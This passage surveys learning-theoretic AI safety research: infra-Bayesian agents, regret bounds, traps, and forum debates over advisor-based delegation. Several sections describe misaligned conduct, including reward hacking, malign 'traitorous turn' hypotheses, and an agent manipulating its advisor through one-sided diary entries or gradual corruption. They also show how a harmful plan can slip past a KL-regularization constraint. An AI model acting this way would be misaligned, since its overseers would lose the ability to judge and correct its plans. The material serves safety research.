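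Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on raises the worst-case value to $50, because the bet then wins half the time whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian agent never gains from randomizing in this way.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, for each action. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the hypothesis can give only a range of possible behaviour for the people around it, who may respond to what the robot did before. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of outcomes always lies in the set for the action taken.

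For the slot machine, one hypothesis might be that each pull has a 50% to 90% chance of paying, and another that the chance is 10% to 50%. Under either hypothesis, the chance may change from pull to pull. The machine that pays 55% of the time satisfies the first hypothesis, which guarantees only 0.5 per pull. An agent that accepts this hypothesis therefore takes the certain 0.6, which is the right choice. If the machine paid 80% of the time, the same agent would forgo 0.2 per round.

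The designer must still supply at least one true hypothesis. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The theory is useful when the designer can correctly describe enough of the environment to guarantee a good result.

### An update that keeps plans consistent

If an agent learns by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and then looking for the worst case again, it can abandon a plan that it was right to choose.

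Suppose a lamp will turn red or green. If it turns red, the agent receives a reward of 1. If it turns green, the agent must choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble. Under the "mostly red" distribution, the lamp turns red with probability 0.8 and the gamble yields 0. Under the "mostly green" distribution, the lamp turns red with probability 0.2 and the gamble yields 1. For simplicity, the agent can't randomize its choice.

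| Plan if the lamp turns green | Value under "mostly red" | Value under "mostly green" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gamble | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Before the lamp turns on, gambling is the better plan. Once it turns green, the gamble's worst-case reward is 0, so an agent that simply applies Bayes' rule to each distribution switches to the certain reward of 0.5.

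The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of the possibilities that the observation has ruled out. For each distribution, the agent stores the probability of what it observed and an offset, which is the expected reward from everything that didn't happen. A plan's value under that distribution is then

offset + (probability of the observation) × (expected reward from here on).

When the lamp turns green, "mostly red" has an offset of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, while "mostly green" has an offset of 0.2 and a probability of 0.8. The gamble is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 in the second. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. Finally, it rescales all the values, which doesn't change their order. If every set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

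The update can also make the agent less cautious. In this example, it accepts a gamble that pays 0 under "mostly red" because, under that distribution, it would probably have received 1 without gambling. The worst-case value averages over everything that could have happened from the start, so it does not separately protect an agent that now faces the gamble.

### The two-action example as one hypothesis or two

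An infra-Bayesian designer can put both versions of action *b* into a single credal set. The worst case is then 0 for *b* and 0.6 for *a*, so the agent takes *a* every time. If it took *b* with probability p, its worst-case value would fall to 0.6(1 − p), so randomizing doesn't help here. The agent never enters the trap, but if *b* was good, it gets 0.4 less in every round than *b* would have given.

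Cohen and Hutter's pessimist takes *b* once it is confident enough that *b* is good. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such belief, so it would decline *b* however likely the good version is, even if the fatal version had a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and the designer had included it only to be safe.

The designer can also treat the two versions as separate hypotheses and assign them probabilities. Each credal set then contains a single distribution, so the agent is an ordinary Bayesian and takes *b* if the good version is likely enough. The agent is cautious only about possibilities to which the designer hasn't assigned probabilities.

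### Learning which partial description is true

The agent generally doesn't know which of its hypotheses is true and has to learn this from experience. Kosoy's thesis studies this problem for bandits. In each round the agent chooses an action, and nature then picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for that action, possibly based on the whole history. The thesis measures regret against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, so the agent competes with someone who knows the credal sets but can't predict what nature will choose from them.

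One of Kosoy's examples is a city's traffic lights. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how many will go to the beach and how many to the cinema, because of factors such as the weather. A hypothesis therefore fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. Suppose one setting of the lights makes beach drivers wait 10 seconds on average and cinema drivers 30, while a second makes everyone wait 25. The agent prefers the second setting because everyone might go to the cinema. If the traffic in fact splits evenly every day, the first setting would have been better, with an average wait of 20 seconds, but the 5-second difference doesn't count as regret.

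Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It keeps a confidence set of hypotheses and repeats three steps.

1. It finds the hypothesis in the set that guarantees the highest reward, and the action that achieves this guarantee.
2. It repeats that action until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the confidence set substantially.
3. It removes the hypotheses that don't fit this average.

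The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it. As in UCRL2, optimism means that the agent either receives the reward it expected under the favoured hypothesis or gathers evidence against that hypothesis.

The agent doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis. If residents never go to the beach, the agent may never learn what beach traffic would have been like, but not knowing this doesn't make it perform any worse.

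Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after N rounds is at most of order R·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√N / S, plus a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and D_W is the number of constraints each hypothesis puts on the average outcome. S is small when a credal set barely touches the edge of the range of possible outcomes, because a tiny error in a constraint can then greatly change the worst case. R is large when the constraints are badly scaled. Kosoy proved that any bound in these terms must depend on both R and S.

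The theorem requires constraints to be equations, such as "the expected total number of trips is 5,000". Safety engineers tend to think in inequalities, such as "the chance of a collision is at most 1%", and Kosoy shows that these can be much harder to learn from. In one family of problems with inequalities in D dimensions, every algorithm has regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) after N rounds. For D = 21, the regret is at least 46,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √N.

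### Forecasts from a betting market

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider range of problems with an algorithm that separates forecasting from acting. The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor reliably makes money if their hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning, so the forecasts can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long.

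A pessimistic bettor also trades in the market and makes money when the market forecasts too much reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the action always gives 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so that hypothesis's bettor never profits from the error, but the pessimistic bettor does.

The algorithm looks for a random mixture of actions for which any plausible hypothesis that guarantees much more reward than the market forecasts also makes different predictions from the market about the outcomes of those actions. The agent therefore either loses little reward or gathers evidence. Appel and Kosoy use the decision-estimation coefficient to bound how much reward the agent can lose while learning almost nothing. They prove that regret can be kept to T raised to some power below 1 if good enough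 forecasts are possible and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as the permitted amount of information shrinks.

For Kosoy's bandits, the new bound grows in proportion to D_Z instead of D_Z². If several hypotheses are true at once, an agent with low regret earns at least about as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

These results ignore computation time. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case in which both the actions and the outcomes fill a ball. Their simpler version plays one action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of about 1/√n. The agent learns something new in only about log n blocks, each of which can add up to n to the regret. In the remaining blocks it loses about 1/√n per round, so its total regret is of order n + T/√n. Blocks of T^(2/3) rounds balance the two terms, and over a million rounds each term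 is then about 10,000 units of reward. A version that ends a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong reduces the regret to order √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an AI model.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so a fast algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list. Then even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't, in general, find its best action quickly.

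### How this differs from robust MDPs

Planning for the worst member of a set of environments is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a robust MDP, each action in each state has a set of possible next-state distributions, and nature chooses among them. Researchers mostly use robust MDPs to train an agent in a simulator for use in the real world. They put a margin around the simulator's probabilities and look for a policy that does well for all probabilities within that margin. This works only if the true probabilities lie within it.

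Appel and Kosoy's agent has no simulator. It acts in the real environment and learns which robust MDP from a large class describes it. Each episode again starts from the same state. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier result by other researchers, adjusted to the same scale of rewards, gives H(SAT²)^(1/3). With six states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are nearly equal after a million episodes, at more than 40% of the maximum possible loss. After a billion episodes, the new bound is about 1.3% of the maximum and the earlier one about 4.6%.

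Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also describe environments that react to the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* includes a test on Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains 1. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But the agent had nothing to learn, because it knew the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

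### The regret bounds do not protect against traps

In both bandit papers and in Appel and Kosoy's general framework, a hypothesis assigns each action one fixed credal set, and nature must choose from it after every history. This makes the bounds useless for the two-action example. If *b* is fatal, *a* gives 0 after the agent has taken *b*, so a true hypothesis must allow *a* to give 0 from the start. The best guaranteed reward is then 0, and an agent that takes *b* in the first round has no regret.

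The episodic version keeps track of states, so a state can be fatal for the rest of an episode, but the next episode starts afresh. If a wrecked robot stayed wrecked across episodes, a true hypothesis would have to allow for a wreck at the start of any episode, which would again lower the benchmark to the reward an agent can get in the trap.

Hypotheses about entire histories could describe traps properly, but the mirror-image argument would still apply. If the left-safe and right-safe environments are separate hypotheses, every algorithm has linear regret under at least one of them. If they form a single hypothesis, no policy can guarantee more than half of the maximum reward, so an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first button has zero regret even though it is ruined half the time.

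The bounds do not make the agent cautious across separate hypotheses either. If the good and fatal versions of *b* are listed as separate hypotheses, an algorithm that follows IUCB's rule will favour the good one and take *b*. The worst-case rule protects the agent in the two-action example only if the designer puts both versions in the same hypothesis, and this protection comes from the decision rule, not from a theorem about learning.

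### The trap-bandit experiment

The paper that includes the Newcomb test also describes the trapped slot machine experiment, in which Bayesian agents with a false prior did badly. One of two machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world can be safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the better machine may also bring a reward of −1,000. The published regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of this catastrophe on each pull of the trapped machine.

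The infra-Bayesian agent assigned equal probabilities to the two ways of assigning the payment rates, but did not assign any to "safe" and "risky". The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. One kind of Bayesian agent always chose the machine with the higher expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling.

| Agent | Share of risky worlds: true / believed | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
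|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% / no belief | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian | 99% / 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Thompson sampling | 99% / 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| Bayesian | 99% / 1% | 65.0% | 610 | 960 |
| Thompson sampling | 99% / 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% / no belief | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Bayesian | 1% / 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% / 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

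In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one that expected safety. It still had some catastrophes, because it had to pull the machines to find out which one was trapped. Its median regret of 9.6 is the expected loss from a single pull of the trapped machine.

In mostly safe worlds, the agent gave up almost everything it could have gained by learning. Its loss of 40 over 100 pulls means it always played the worse machine. The 1.5% figure for the Bayesian agents is uncertain. Catastrophes can happen only in risky worlds, which should make up just 1% of these runs, so there were probably too few runs to measure their frequency well.

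The comparison depends heavily on the false prior. At a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, the trapped machine loses an average reward of 10 per pull, compared with the 0.4 that the better machine gains in a safe world. A Bayesian agent that knew which machine paid more would therefore avoid that machine if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a good estimate of this probability, but many Bayesian agents with merely vague priors wouldn't need one either.

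The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the true environment is missing from the class. Every agent's hypotheses included both the safe and the risky worlds, and only their weights were wrong. The catastrophe isn't a trap in the formal sense either, since the agent loses 1,000 and can then keep pulling arms as before. The experimenters presented their agent at a workshop as a proof of concept for stateless problems with few hypotheses. They acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly, and they leave multi-step decisions to future work.

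## Disputes over which formalism is appropriate

Researchers who accept all these proofs still disagree about which ones are relevant to safety. They have argued about it mostly in comments on forum posts, and Kosoy took part in many of these discussions.

### Accidents and intentions

Rohin Shah, who had written about Kosoy's work on delegation, wondered whether traps deserve so much attention. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to do something catastrophic and irreversible by accident. He was much more worried about a system that works against people and does such a thing on purpose.

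Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance, if described suitably. An agent that hacks its reward channel seems to be attacking its designers, but one can also describe it as not knowing which states are corrupt, meaning states where the reward no longer matches what the designers intended. An advisor who never leads the agent into such states supplies the missing knowledge. The designer only has to replace the corrupt states in each hypothesis with an inescapable zero-reward state, then run posterior sampling with delegation as before.

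Kosoy's other example is a malign hypothesis, one that describes an agent with its own aims. Its predictions are correct until a "traitorous turn", after which they are meant to lure the real agent into a catastrophe. At that point, it recommends an action that, according to the true hypothesis, the advisor would never take. Because the surviving hypotheses disagree, the agent delegates to the advisor, whose choice is evidence against the malign hypothesis.

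This defence works only while the agent retains the true hypothesis. Suppose the class doesn't contain the truth, so the best honest hypothesis is an approximation. Suppose also that the malign one starts out equally likely but assigns each observation a 10% higher probability. After 73 observations, the honest hypothesis has a probability below 0.1%. An agent with a threshold of η = 0.001 then discards it, leaving no honest hypothesis whose predictions differ from the malign one's at the turn.

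Shah similarly argued that the algorithm needs the right set of hypotheses, and that finding this set seemed to be the main difficulty. He expected a realistic prior to contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any generally intelligent agent needs a rich prior that favours simple hypotheses, and that an AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of people, so modelling the advisor as well should not be much harder. This is a good reason to expect such an agent to have some model of its advisor, but Kosoy's regret bound requires an exact one.

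Kosoy made one exception, for "non-Cartesian daemons". These are harmful processes that arise inside the agent's computation and affect the world other than through its official actions, so no rule about which actions to delegate can stop them.

Shah's doubt would be much weaker if someone proved a regret bound for environments with traps, using hypotheses that are only partly correct and may include malign ones. Kosoy's delegation theorem allows traps but requires the hypothesis class to contain the true environment. The infra-Bayesian theorems require only a partial description of the environment, but they don't protect against traps.

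### Can an agent be optimal in the limit and still be safe?

A longer exchange took place under Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda, a plan to base AI safety on theorems about learning. No agent can learn to act well in every environment, because some environments contain traps. Kosoy therefore looks for a class of environments that is narrow enough to be learnable but broad enough to explain why intelligence succeeds in the real world.

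One speculative answer was that people live in a fairly forgiving environment. A small group cannot easily ruin all of humanity, and new genes have arisen for billions of years without ending life on Earth. A commenter objected that most species have died out, and that people avoid some disasters, such as nuclear war and ozone damage from CFCs, by thinking ahead. No one is born knowing about either danger, and no one could discover the necessary science and policy alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that each generation can learn from the previous ones, and that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent.

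Kosoy then tried to state the idea more precisely, using a sequence of increasingly powerful learners. The first learner rarely falls into traps, so it can run for a while at little risk. What it learns lets the second act more boldly at an equally low risk, and so on. In such an environment, the learners find out about a trap before they reach it. The total risk still depends on the number of learners. If each of 100 learners has a 1% risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 63%, so the risk has to keep shrinking for later learners.

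The commenter thought that humanity had already reached a level it could not explore safely, since exploring it fully would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy answered that this was the opposite of what the condition describes, because people already know enough to avoid nuclear war, and a posterior-sampling agent doesn't have to try something that its beliefs rule out. The commenter then asked about an agent that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. Such an agent would start a war with 5% probability each time it drew a hypothesis, so the chance of war after 60 draws would be about 95%.

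Kosoy suggested that the agent should first discount hypotheses under which its own policy would do badly. Leaving out some details, the proposal multiplies the prior probability of each environment by

e^(−β × regret),

where the regret is what the Bayes-optimal policy would lose in that environment and β is a number the designer chooses. The policy depends on the new probabilities and the new probabilities depend on the policy, so one looks for a solution in which they agree.

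In the two-action example, suppose the agent gives the good hypothesis a 5% probability. It therefore takes *a*, and loses 0.4 per round if *b* is good. With β = 10, the formula reduces the probability of the good hypothesis to about 0.1%, and the chance that a posterior sampler takes *b* at least once in 60 draws falls from 95% to about 6%. If the "inspect" action is available, the agent can do well under both hypotheses, so the formula leaves its beliefs almost unchanged.

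The formula also works in the other direction, making a danger improbable only because the agent would suffer from it. If the agent initially gives the good hypothesis a probability of 61%, it takes *b*, and loses 0.6 per round if *b* is fatal. The formula raises that probability to 99.8%.

The commenter called the proposal a hack because the agent would assume that the environment is kind to it "in a magical fashion". The commenter thought it would be better to assume the specific features of the world that let people avoid traps: physical laws are the same everywhere, the effects of most local actions die out, and a small thing, such as a city, can model a larger one, such as a nation. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and added that some of them amount to the claim that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody pushes it too hard in one direction.

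Kosoy and the commenter disagreed about the aim. The commenter concluded that no asymptotically optimal agent would be useful and also have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes. The commenter thought asymptotic optimality was a suitable standard for limited problems, but that for decisions that steer a civilization, one should choose a good prior and maximize expected utility. Kosoy objected mainly that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very poorly in particular worlds. For example, an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell will never lift the arm, and so will never learn otherwise. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". The first people to experiment with electricity or chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but there were few other ways to make progress.

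The theorem about destroyed or incapacitated agents supports the commenter only against agents that must become optimal in every computable environment. Kosoy wants a smaller class of environments and takes a different limit, in which the horizon grows but the agent's whole life counts, so an agent that enters a trap on the first day has failed. The weakness in this position is that nobody has described the smaller class. Kosoy acknowledged that a description can easily become circular, because any learnable class can be described as the environments in which a certain learner avoids traps. To win the argument, Kosoy would need a description that doesn't mention the learner, a regret bound for every environment that fits it, and some reason to believe that our world fits it too. Whether our world fits is partly a question for physics and history.

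### The brick: regret, cost and events

Kosoy's theorem about an advisor who takes better actions more often uses the notion of an avoidable event. One commenter argued that a brick thrown in the agent's face in round 2 would count as avoided even if it hit the agent every time, because one brick does the agent almost no harm in the long run.

The details of the comment rest on a misreading of Kosoy's definition, which requires the agent to be able to avoid the event for a period that grows faster than its horizon. The commenter let the period be a single round. The objection to regret still holds. If each hit loses the agent one step's maximum reward, a bound that allows it to lose 10% of the maximum reward over a million steps allows 100,000 hits.

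The obvious reply is that the designer should put whatever matters into the reward. To discourage an event, the designer can make the loss last by counting every later reward as zero, as Kosoy does with corrupt states, so that the event becomes a trap. A bigger one-step penalty isn't enough, because the theorems scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a single step can never lose the agent more than 1. Suppose that the best policy avoids the event and earns 0.6 per step, that no policy can earn more, and that the agent's regret is at most 3% of the return from earning 1 at every step. The agent can then cause the event near the start with a probability of at most 5%, since 5% of 0.6 is 3%. For an event at any time in the first 1/(1 − γ) steps, the limit is about 14%, because a late event forfeits less of the discounted reward.

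This conversion helps only with events that the designer thought of. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that agents in general settings will inevitably meet situations they weren't prepared for, and that no "universally correct" reward function, whether designed or learned in advance, can handle the resulting uncertainty. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that designers could program an agent to avoid all bad outcomes if they could define them all, but that they can't do so in a sufficiently complex environment.

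Regret also depends on how one describes the agent's uncertainty. In the heaven-or-hell problem, no agent can have low regret in both environments. Kosoy considers a version in which a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button leads to heaven. No policy has a better than even chance of reaching heaven, so an agent that presses either button has zero regret, even though its chance of ending up in hell is 50% in both versions.

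The three measures of safety treat a single terrible second in a million steps as follows.

| What the theorem limits | What the designer must specify | Effect of one terrible second |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | A reward | Costs at most one reward, unless the rewards afterwards are also lower |
| Expected cost | A cost signal and a limit | Adds at most one unit of cost, which the limit may allow |
| Probability of an event | The event, or a family of events | Breaks the guarantee, if the event is covered |

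A limit on harmful events is closest to what most people mean by safety, although a robot can satisfy it by never moving. Plaut and colleagues' last reduction derives a guarantee about reward from a guarantee about events. No theorem can derive a limit on events from a regret bound if the reward leaves those events out, because two environments with identical rewards give the agent identical regret even if people get hurt in only one of them.

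Kosoy nevertheless has a reason to work with regret, because regret lets researchers ask which guarantees any algorithm at all could satisfy, whereas the limits on events in the theorems about pessimistic agents apply to particular designs. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* distinguishes researchers who start with a particular algorithm, such as the human brain's, from those who start with the properties they want an algorithm to have, and doesn't place Kosoy in the first group.

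### Safe in the limit, or for a whole lifetime

Cohen had proved, under some assumptions, that a certain agent would be harmless in the limit with probability 1. In *Value learning is only asymptotically safe*, he asked whether designers could aim for a stronger guarantee. He imagined an agent that correctly learns people's values from its observations. Since it could learn almost any set of values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory so that it records such a sequence. The probability is tiny but positive, so the agent can't be called safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1. Cohen thought a competent learner could cope in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low level.

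Cohen didn't think this made the agent unsafe, and called such freak radiation a risk he was willing to take. If misleading the agent takes 1,000 particular flips, each with a one-in-a-million probability, the chance of them all happening is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. One reader added that an agent with more experience would probably need more false data to change its beliefs. Another suspected there were many other risks that designers could never entirely remove, and thought the argument a useful reminder that even a faultless design would not be perfectly safe.

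An agent can be safe in the limit and still pose much larger risks than this. Suppose an agent causes a disaster at step t with probability 1/t², starting at step 2. With probability 1 it eventually stops causing disasters, so it is safe in the limit. But it has a 50% chance of causing at least one.

Kosoy commented that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically". This is right in that the theorem covers the agent's whole life, but its regret bound is informative only for very long horizons. Another reader asked what the key assumptions were, and thought they seemed to be that the world is an MDP and that a human can recognize the actions that lead to catastrophe. The theorem also assumes that the agent's computer does what the algorithm prescribes, so it doesn't cover errors caused by cosmic rays.

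A commenter also objected to the post's title, arguing that Cohen had shown only that nobody yet had a stronger result for value learning. The commenter suggested a "probably approximately correct" bound, under which the agent would, by a given time, be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, with δ shrinking over time. This seemed feasible for MDPs but probably not for general environments. Cohen thanked the commenter for the pointer and took the objection to mean that the commenter would have preferred a title saying that value learning is not safe with probability 1.

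Cohen's later safety theorems, proved with Hutter and with Ebtekar, cover the whole run in general environments. They answer his question, but they guarantee safety only relative to a mentor, and neither agent can be run in practice as defined. If someone proved a usefully small bound on lifetime risk for an agent that could be built, there would be little reason to settle for asymptotic safety.

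### When every plan looks fatal

Kosoy's paranoid agent avoids lifting its arm because it thinks doing so is likely enough to lead to hell. An agent that judges each plan by its outcome under the worst hypothesis it considers has a more serious problem, since an improbable danger counts as much as a probable one. If its hypotheses are varied enough, every plan is fatal under some hypothesis, including doing nothing.

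Suppose an agent gives a 98% probability to a harmless environment, 1% to one in which moving is fatal and 1% to one in which standing still is fatal. A pessimistic agent that keeps its most probable hypotheses until their total probability reaches 95% keeps only the harmless one and moves freely. With a threshold of 99.5%, it keeps all three. Moving and standing still then both have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

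Partly for this reason, Cohen and Hutter make the degree of pessimism adjustable. Their agent also calls its mentor when every plan might lead to nothing. Infra-Bayesian designers can choose hypotheses under which at least one action guarantees a decent result. Neither reply shows that a useful setting exists for a given task. Bengio and colleagues' most cautious guardrail blocked nearly everything, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would have to wait far too long to be useful in order to protect fully against a complicated catastrophe.

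The objection would fail if somebody proved that a pessimistic agent with an acceptable level of risk does most of the work itself after a realistic number of steps. The existing theorems show that requests for help eventually become rare. Until then, an agent with a mentor isn't paralysed, but the mentor does the work.

### Where a mentor's safety comes from

The guarantees for agents that ask for help either require a mentor who avoids catastrophe or ensure only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. Shah likewise observed that, in safe exploration in general, an agent that must never violate a constraint needs a mentor or parent who already satisfies it. Critics conclude that such theorems move the problem from the agent to the mentor.

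The critic of Kosoy's research agenda asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists, since a person would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world, to know which actions are catastrophic. Kosoy agreed that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not when working with an AI. Even if the AI acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor couldn't see the reasoning behind those actions and so couldn't simply take over.

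The critic objected that an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't take sensible actions in the middle of a plan to build one. Kosoy's remedy is for the advisor to write the reasons for a complicated plan in a diary before acting on it. The agent treats writing in the diary as one more action in its environment. Since the advisor never carries out such a plan without first explaining it, the agent is not allowed to either. Kosoy replied that an advisor who doesn't understand reactors would not build one without having read an explanation, so the agent would not build one without writing that explanation.

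Shah raised a harder case, in which an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has built a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realize it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy again answered that an advisor wouldn't build something so strange without understanding it. But Kosoy admitted that the diary isn't enough to prevent manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of in favor of a plan, and none against it. Kosoy hoped to fix this with a form of debate.

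Shah asked whether the approach adds any safety beyond having a human review every action. Kosoy replied that the current version is more or less a way to do such a review with less human effort and a conservative reviewer. The theorem supports this modest claim. Over a long horizon, the agent delegates on only a tiny share of steps, so one person can in effect review far more actions than they could read.

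A review is still only as good as the reviewer's judgement in the situations that come up. Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in a million steps in familiar situations, but once in a hundred steps in situations that only the agent would have created. If 1% of the mentor's steps are in the second kind of situation, the average risk per step is about one in ten thousand. Testing the mentor alone would underestimate this risk a hundredfold.

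Kosoy's general method is to solve the problem for an ideal human first and then remove the ideal properties one at a time. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy cited the step from a soft maximizer to a merely sane advisor as an example, and added that a later scheme, HTDL, assumes even less.

Kosoy's proposal to keep the agent statistically close to its advisor would also relax the assumptions. For example, the agent might be allowed to follow any course of action with at most 1,000 times the probability that the advisor would follow it. If the advisor causes a catastrophe in one run out of a million, the agent then causes one in at most one run out of a thousand. This guarantee holds if the designer can compare the agent with the real advisor. In practice, the agent would have to learn a model of the advisor. If the agent has never observed the advisor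 in a situation that could lead to catastrophe, the model may give the catastrophe a probability of one in a thousand, and the limit would then allow a catastrophe in every run.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a closely related constraint, KL regularization, which was then standard for language models. It penalizes the agent for actions that a trusted policy would be unlikely to take. The paper shows that this constraint is unreliable for an advanced agent if a Bayesian model stands in for the trusted policy. For example, if the model gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the trusted policy would follow some harmful plan throughout, the agent can follow the whole plan for a total penalty of at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14, however long the plan is. In the paper's experiment, reinforcement learning on a language model gave some evidence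 that the theory is relevant in practice, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

Another question is how to handle harm to the agent itself or to its communication channel with the advisor. The standard model draws a sharp boundary between agent and environment. Shah worried about relying on this boundary, though he allowed that an advisor who knew about the resulting problems might avoid them like any other trap. Kosoy agreed, and proposed treating any event that breaks the boundary as the destruction of the agent. Destruction is irreversible from the agent's point of view, so it is a trap, and the theorem applies.

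This is convincing for a robot that might crush its own computer, because a sensible advisor would never do that and the agent can learn this by watching. It is less convincing for the channel to the advisor, which can fail gradually. An agent might slowly persuade its advisor to approve more and more, without any single step that a careful person would refuse. The theorem with a sane advisor assumes that corruption is all or nothing and that the advisor never causes it, but Kosoy acknowledged that real corruption may be continuous and that a real advisor would avoid most of it but not all.

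Suppose a theorem assumed good judgement from the mentor only in situations the mentor would have reached alone. If it still limited the risk after the agent had changed the world, it would show that a mentor can solve the problem. No such theorem exists yet for general environments.
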